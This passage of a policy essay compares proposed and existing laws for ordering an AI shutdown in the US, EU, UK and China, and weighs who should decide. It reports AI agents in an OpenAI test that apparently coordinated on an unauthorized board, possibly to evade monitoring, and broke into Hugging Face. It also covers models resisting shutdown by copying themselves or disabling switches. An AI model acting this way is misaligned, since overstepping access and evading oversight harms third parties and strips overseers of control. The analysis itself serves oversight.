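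METR, an independent evaluator, gave a fuller account in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

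Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and press reports linked the bill to the break-in. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The sponsors seem to have written most of the bill without this incident in mind, which may explain why it fits the incident so awkwardly.

The size test is easy. OpenAI's most advanced models almost certainly used more than $100 million of computing power.

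It is less clear whether OpenAI would meet the bill's conditions about customers and revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers a company that offers "such technology" to others and earned $500 million from "such technology" the year before. If the phrase means the particular model, OpenAI would not qualify, because the model had no customers and earned no revenue. That reading would also exempt every new model until the calendar year after its release, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted. If the phrase means all the company's large AI systems, OpenAI would qualify. This second reading makes more sense of the bill, although the first is closer to its wording.

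Two of the four kinds of incident probably do not apply, because no public account describes the agents resisting an order to shut down, and nobody is known to have died or lost $100 million. The other two fit well. Attacking an outside company was not a goal OpenAI had set, and if the agents used the message board to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, that would count as concealment.

Whether the incident is covered then depends on the exclusion for testing, since a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident took place during a structured test that, by OpenAI's own account, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The government could answer that the agents left the controlled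 environment when they entered Hugging Face's computers, and that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test.

The government has the better argument about red-teaming. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI could rely on those words instead. On a strict reading, the bill would not have applied to the incident its supporters cite most often. The same exclusion would have made it hard to apply the bill to Anthropic's models, which gained access to outside companies during security tests the same year.

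The exclusion is sensible because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every success might test less. Lawmakers could keep the exclusion except when a test affects computers whose owner has not agreed to take part. Only Congress could make this change, because the bill lets the department revise the definitions of the companies and technology covered but not the definition of an incident. The department could deal with the revenue problem without Congress.

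### A switch that only the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. Unlike the House bill, it would leave the decision to use the switch with the company (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*), so it would not let the government order a shutdown.

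On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. He warned that a model able to improve itself repeatedly might, in the worst case, escape effective human control. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he argued that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical programs, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

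The next day Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", as quoted in WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His complaint about procedure is fair, since unanimous consent would have skipped hearings and amendments. His example about doctors is weaker, because lawmakers can exempt small programs with a threshold, as the House bill does, and most prescription software can already be switched off by closing it. A hospital program that runs on one of the largest models is a harder problem. The hospital would not need its own switch, but it would lose the program if somebody used the developer's switch to shut down the model.

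Kennedy's approach would give a company that wants to stop its model the means to do so, but it would not help against a company that refuses for commercial reasons. Colgan and colleagues expect such refusals to be one of the main cases where officials need a stronger power.

### Where Congress stands

In September senators of both parties expected nothing to pass soon. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, as saying that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a bipartisan one covering national security, civil liberties and worker protections. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said the industry should slow down, so lawmakers could not blame the delay entirely on the companies' public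 position. Kennedy blamed his own party, telling Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

A draft law from Anthropic would have let the government block an AI model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic had circulated the draft privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

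The House bill would let officials order a shutdown before a judge reviews it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the review first. A judge can move quickly when the evidence is clear, so the delay might be only a day. The standard of proof matters more than the delay, because a judge might well decide that Colgan and colleagues' cyber agent, though it was extorting money from hospitals, was not yet an imminent catastrophe.

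Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Giella reports that President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu to the fourth-highest post in their leadership. He wants his bill passed in the "lame duck" session, the weeks before the new Congress meets in January 2027. At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, he will have to introduce it again.

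Two other House bills would support a shutdown but would not give anyone the power to order one. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access. Such guidelines might have helped in the cyber agent example, where no complete list of the agent's accounts existed.

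The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers oversight of the most advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan described a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu says he would reject any bill that stops states from going further. Leaders may prefer to pass one large AI law instead of several small ones, so this dispute could delay a shutdown power even though few members object to the power itself.

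### California

California came close to requiring a shutdown switch in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that someone else had stolen or downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to switch off a customer's work, which the House bill does not require.

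Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. The first objection applies equally to the House bill's threshold.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The House bill copies the 15-day deadline but not the 24-hour one, which is more useful in an emergency. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026). Such a lawsuit can change a company's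 later behavior, but it comes too late to stop the system involved.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the requirement to have a stop button is separate from an order to use it. High-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids or select job applicants, must have a stop button or something similar that lets the people overseeing them halt them safely. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

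National authorities can order the company responsible for a risky system to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authorities can ban the system. Recall is a stronger remedy than withdrawal because it can include disabling a system that customers already have.

For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the European Commission holds this power. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The request has legal force, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

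All of these rules come from product safety law, which is based on the idea that the danger lies in selling something. A developer that withdrew a model from the European market could keep running it on its own servers, or for customers elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI could have raised much the same objection to the Act as to the House bill.

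### Britain and China

British ministers could probably already order an AI shutdown under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws are too slow or too weak, the government can make emergency regulations. These can allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. They expire after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so officials would be using it for the first time during a crisis.

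A proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill dealt with AI emergencies more directly. Even without the amendment, the government's November 2025 bill would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation and let a minister give binding directions to regulated companies when a security breach threatens the country. A minister might use this power to make a data centre disconnect an AI system that had broken into its network. It is less clear whether the power would cover a system that attacked people elsewhere without breaking into the data centre's own network. The bill has one advantage over its American counterpart, which is that the minister could direct the company that runs the data centre.

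China has comparable powers and fewer legal obstacles to using them, although its published laws contain no procedure for a runaway AI system. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security emergency if the State Council, the national cabinet, approves. Rules on generative AI that took effect in 2023 let regulators suspend a service if its provider seriously breaks the law or ignores an order to correct a violation. Those rules mainly concern illegal content and services offered to the public, so they might not cover a laboratory's internal test, though the government would have other ways to put pressure on the laboratory.

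### Trigger, decision-maker, speed and appeal

Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers who want a kill switch have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use it, what it would shut off and when. That is a fair description of the debate as a whole, but the House bill specifies all three, even if some of its choices are poor. The table leaves out Kennedy's bill and SB 1047 because neither would let officials order a shutdown on their own authority.

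| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | National security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | Can take effect at once | Very limited review by courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two others | "As soon as practicable" | To the secretary, then an appeals court; the order stays in force |
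| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Depends on the judge | The government must persuade a court first |
| EU AI Act, risky systems | Risk to health, safety or rights | National authorities | Up to 15 working days | National courts |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Broken rules or a serious risk across the EU | European Commission | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
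| UK Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | Threat of serious damage | Ministers, then Parliament | Can take effect at once | Courts |
| China's Cybersecurity Law (in force) | Major public security emergency | State Council | No published deadline | Little prospect of one |

The powers that officials could use fastest are also the most vaguely defined. Export controls and Britain's emergency regulations don't require a particular kind of AI incident, so officials could act on a warning, whereas the House bill would make them wait until something had happened. Export controls also give companies the least room to appeal, because Congress exempted them from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers.

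European law is the slowest. It allows fifteen working days, which is reasonable for a biased recruitment program but far too long for an agent that is copying itself. The Commission could ask for faster action on a general-purpose model, but a developer that disagreed would have little reason to hurry until the Commission had decided on a fine.

The deadlines in the table don't show how long a shutdown would take in practice. "As soon as practicable" could mean minutes for a company that has rehearsed a shutdown and days for one that hasn't.

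### Carrying out the order

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for neglecting how to carry out a shutdown. That criticism does not fit Kennedy's bill, which requires a shutdown mechanism and gives no official a decision to make. It is also somewhat unfair to the House bill, which would require companies to build the means of shutting down before an emergency, keep the evidence, confirm that they had obeyed and submit to inspection. The House bill would also give the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

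But these provisions all assume that the company receiving the order can stop the system. In the cyber agent example, the secretary could not have sent an effective order to any of the three companies involved. The firm running the agent would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer had no control over the agent. The data centre's operator could have stopped the agent, but it only rented out space and machines.

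The criticism is therefore right about the case that most worries Colgan and colleagues, in which the developer cannot or will not act. The House bill covers the early steps of a shutdown but not the later ones, when officials would have to close a building, cut its network connections or disconnect its electricity. Semafor raises a related doubt, that a model may resist by hiding its motives, copying itself or disabling the switch. The bill treats such resistance as grounds for an order, but the order would go to the company whose switch had just failed.

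Colgan and colleagues call their report a diagnosis and propose no law. Some of the gaps look fairly easy to close. Congress could let the secretary send orders to data centre operators and cloud companies, which SB 1047 would have prepared for such orders, and require each company to keep someone on call who can carry them out. It could require a yearly rehearsal. It could also protect companies that obey from being sued by their customers, which the House bill does not do. Cutting off electricity would be more difficult, because federal and state authorities share control of the grid and an order would also have to cover the data centre's own generators. Shutting down servers abroad would be harder still, because the House bill would let officials investigate outside the United States only where other laws allow it, and an order to a foreign data centre would need the help of that country's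 government.

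## Who should hold the power to shut AI down, and how it could go wrong

An official who can order a data centre to stop a runaway AI system can also stop a harmless one, by mistake or for political gain. Hackers could take over the shutdown system, and the official might hesitate when the danger is real. Governments and companies have had all of these problems with other emergency powers, including internet shutdowns and stock market trading halts.

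### False alarms

On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. He could send it without anyone else's approval. Nobody had prepared a message to cancel it, and the correction took 38 minutes. The agency then required two people to approve each alert. Shutting down AI servers likewise calls for a second person to confirm the order and a rehearsed way to turn the servers back on.

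The software used to detect AI training will also make mistakes. Ansari describes programs that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but only in data centres whose operators were not trying to hide it. No published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, for AI training, so a government that relied on it would not know how many alarms were false.

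Stock exchanges limit the harm from false alarms by keeping most halts short. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, and again at 13 percent. Only a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 7 percent drop triggered a halt four times in March 2020, and each time trading resumed automatically. An AI shutdown could also expire after a day or two unless officials renewed it.

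A publicly known trigger can cause the panic it was meant to prevent. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and on 7 January trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators abandoned the system that evening, after four trading days. Similarly, a developer might hurry to finish a training run before it reached a trigger, or an AI system that expected a shutdown might copy itself sooner. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the legal standard for a shutdown but not the exact readings that set off a monitor.

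### Political and commercial abuse

Governments often use internet shutdowns against their critics. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or armed conflict. In August 2019 the Indian government cut off phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's autonomy. It restored full-speed mobile internet only after 18 months.

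India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that orders to shut down the internet must be public, temporary, necessary and proportionate. These are sensible conditions for an AI shutdown too, but they had limited effect in India. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the central government kept no records of internet shutdowns and had never studied whether they worked. Access Now counted 84 in India in 2024. An AI shutdown law should require officials to publish each order, because courts can't review orders they don't know about, and to report afterwards on what it achieved.

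A company might also try to have a rival shut down. The legal researchers Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter studied copyright complaints that asked Google to remove links from its search results, and found that 57 percent came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Complaining was easy, and Google had a legal incentive to remove links before checking the complaints. Officials who receive a report about a dangerous AI system should therefore check it themselves, and the law could penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

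AI companies have better lawyers than most people in Kashmir do, which gives them some protection. But good lawyers would not have helped Anthropic much in June 2026, because the government's export-control order left very little for a court to review. If officials had acted out of political hostility, the company would have struggled to prove it.

### Capture by an attacker

In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers got into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The hackers did this with Viasat's ordinary network controls, which were not designed as a kill switch.

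Island Problem's *Centralized Off-Switch*, which supports a worldwide off-switch for AI chips, admits that a company or country might infiltrate it to turn off competitors' data centres. An attacker who stole the private keys for Petrie's off-switch could sign his own licences and run as many chips as he liked. Destroying every copy of the keys would eventually disable all the chips permanently, because nobody could renew their licences.

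Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. Backups protect against a key being destroyed but give thieves more places to steal it from, so they are safest when no single backup is enough to sign a licence.

### Failure to use the power

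A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Within weeks the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, but the FAA did not do so until 13 March.

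Grounding the planes would have immediately cost money for airlines and for Boeing, which disputed that the design was unsafe. An official considering an AI shutdown would face similar pressure. Customers would blame her at once for an outage, but if she prevented a disaster, nobody could be sure it would have happened. Agreeing in advance on what evidence requires action would make it harder to keep postponing the decision. Milder measures, such as suspending one account, would also make postponement harder because they do less harm when officials are wrong.

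### A rule for deciding

The rule for closing a shared building applies to any shutdown. Officials should act if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a disaster if nobody acts, *e* is the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, *L* is the loss from the disaster, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown.

Suppose *e* is 0.5, *L* is $100 billion and *C* is $1 billion. The threshold for *p*, which is *C* / (*e* × *L*), is then 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. It rises quickly if the shutdown is less likely to work:

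| Chance that the shutdown works (*e*) | Chance of disaster needed to justify it (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

If *e* is below 0.01, no probability of disaster would justify the shutdown. Registering chips and rehearsing shutdowns raise *e*, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Shorter orders have the same effect because they lower *C*. If a week's shutdown costs $1 billion, spread evenly over the days, a 0.3 percent chance of disaster would be enough to justify a one-day shutdown that works equally well.

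The rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can also wait. Suppose they put *p* at 3 percent. Acting now gains $0.5 billion on average, because it prevents an expected loss of $1.5 billion at a cost of $1 billion. If a day's investigation would reveal whether the danger was real, and *e* would fall only to 0.3 by then, waiting would gain $0.87 billion, since they would pay for a shutdown only if it was needed. But if *e* would fall to 0.1 because the system was spreading, waiting would gain only $0.27 billion, and they should act at once.

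Several other considerations do not fit into the formula:

- **Rights.** A shutdown may silence people who use the system to publish or organise, and the dollar cost doesn't measure that. The Indian court's requirement of necessity means choosing a less restrictive measure if one would work, even if it costs the government more.
- **Irreversible loss.** Officials can usually reverse a shutdown, but nobody can reverse human extinction. If *L* is practically infinite, however, the rule would justify stopping every AI system forever on the slightest suspicion. Requiring specific evidence about a particular system would avoid this.
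- **Repeated false alarms.** When the chance of disaster is exactly 2 percent, 49 of every 50 shutdowns are unnecessary. Operators who have lived through dozens may obey more slowly, which lowers *e* and raises the threshold for the next one.
- **Disagreement about *p*.** If one agency puts the chance at 1 percent and another at 5 percent, the rule tells the first to wait and the second to act. The law has to settle whose estimate counts.

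### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Countries would disagree about remote shutdown controls as well as probabilities. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company over fears that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as evidence that Nvidia had already developed the technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, or hidden means of access, and the regulator published no proof that the H20 had one. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

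The suspicion had some basis, because at least one American lawmaker wanted a control of this kind. Reuters had reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, focused on detecting smuggling.

Nvidia then rejected kill switches altogether in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and that its chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares building in a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages, in which researchers found serious flaws.

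These are good arguments against a secret control, or one that a single stolen key could operate, but they are weaker against an off-switch whose design is public and whose keys several parties share. A law could also exempt the chips in medical scanners. The dealer comparison is harder to answer, because even a well-designed switch would let somebody else stop a machine its owner had paid for. Nvidia also wanted to keep its Chinese customers, so it had a commercial reason to reject any off-switch.

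China would need a way to check that a chip contained only the controls its makers had disclosed. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits. If Chinese engineers could join the audits, China would not have to rely on Nvidia's word.

### Where location checks stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In the committee's announcement, one supporter praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". A government that presents chip controls as a way to beat China will find it hard to persuade China that later controls are for everyone's safety.

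The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose signals from the chips, periodic inspections or another method. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move smuggled chips first. The chip industry has doubts about feasibility, but the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100.

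By July the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the bill in the final defence package. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

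Nvidia has begun to move in the same direction. On 30 November it announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, though it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the water, and it is far too imprecise to find a server during an emergency.

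Neither the bill nor the software would turn off a chip. But Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. That requirement is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

### Company, minister, court or agency

| Who decides | Speed | Accountability | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Minutes if it has rehearsed | Mainly to customers and shareholders | Poor, since it loses money by acting and the AI may have compromised its systems |
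| A minister | Hours | To parliament and voters | Poor against political pressure |
| A court | Hours or days | Written reasons and an appeal | Good, but it relies on evidence from others |
| An independent agency | Hours if experts are on call | To lawmakers and courts | Good against politicians, weaker against industry |
| An international body | Probably days or longer | To its member states | Depends on who has a veto |
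| Several parties who must agree | Slower with each added party | Each can blame the others | Good if they are truly independent |

The company should always be able to stop its own system, because it can act first, but it should not be the only one with that power, since its interests may conflict with the public's. A minister can also act quickly, but the Indian shutdowns show how easily a government can confuse a threat to itself with a threat to the public.

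An independent agency can build up the technical knowledge that ministers and judges lack. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. But the FAA was slow to act on the 737 MAX. It had delegated much of its safety work to Boeing employees, and an AI agency that depended on developers for its staff and information could become just as reluctant to act.

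An international body would be better suited to a worldwide halt than to a fast-moving incident. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports violations, but it cannot close a reactor. It can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The strongest AI powers would probably want a similar veto.

The best arrangement would probably let an agency order a shutdown for two or three days on its own judgement and require a court to approve anything longer. US law already uses this approach for temporary restraining orders. An order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents. The company would get a hearing but could not use it to delay the shutdown.

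### How many parties must agree

Requiring several parties to agree to a shutdown protects against one that is mistaken, dishonest or hacked. Suppose five organisations judge a harmless system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to stop it. If any one can order a shutdown, the system has a 41 percent chance of being shut down. If three must agree, the chance is below 1 percent.

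Requiring unanimity, however, would often prevent a shutdown that is needed. If the system is dangerous and each organisation has an 80 percent chance of recognising this, at least three will do so 94 percent of the time, but all five only 33 percent of the time. A majority rule therefore works well whether or not the system is dangerous. As with the unilateralist's curse, these figures assume that the organisations make mistakes independently, so the advantage shrinks if all five rely on the same monitor.

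With Petrie's off-switch, chips stop when the authority does nothing, so its members must agree to keep them running rather than to shut them down. If all five organisations had to sign each licence, any one of them could stop every chip by refusing, but if three signatures were enough, three would have to refuse.

Two rival countries could not solve the problem by holding one key each. If chips needed both signatures to keep running, either country could turn off the other's chips by refusing to sign, which is what China feared in 2025. If one signature was enough, either could keep every chip running, however strongly the other objected. They would need other countries or an independent body to hold further keys, and would have to trust those holders. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorities, but does not say how they would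 decide.

### Whether a lawful power would reduce vigilantism

A credible shutdown power would weaken saboteurs' claim that lawful means will fail, because anyone with evidence of an emergency could take it to an official able to act. No country has yet passed a law designed for AI emergencies of this kind, so nobody can test whether such a law reduces attacks by comparing them before and after it passes.

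Research on ordinary crime gives some hope that better policing can reduce support for vigilantism. The criminologist Amy Nivette found that people in Latin America who considered the police and courts ineffective or illegitimate were more likely to support vigilantism. That does not prove that better policing would change their minds, but the political scientist Anna Wilke tested this in South Africa by giving randomly chosen households an alarm that alerted the police. These households became more willing to rely on the police and less willing to resort to mob violence. Wilke's results suggest that the reason may be greater fear of punishment for joining a mob rather than greater satisfaction with the police.

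The comparison with AI is loose, because a South African mob usually punishes something the law already forbids, such as theft, whereas opponents of AI object to something legal. An emergency power would leave AI development legal until something went wrong, so it would not satisfy a person who thinks the first serious failure could kill everyone, or a resident who wants a data centre to move elsewhere.

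Even a ban may not satisfy everyone. After France banned genetically modified maize, some campaigners moved on to another target. Two years after the ban, activists destroyed a trial of modified vines at a public research institute in Colmar.

Using the power badly could make violence more likely. Jan Rydzak, who studies digital rights, found that internet shutdowns in India were followed by an increase in violent protest, perhaps because peaceful protest needs more communication and coordination than violent protest does. If a government used an AI emergency law to silence its critics, or had clear evidence of danger and did nothing, it would strengthen the belief that lawful methods are useless. A shutdown power might persuade some frightened people to call an official instead of acting alone, but only if they had reason to expect the official to listen.
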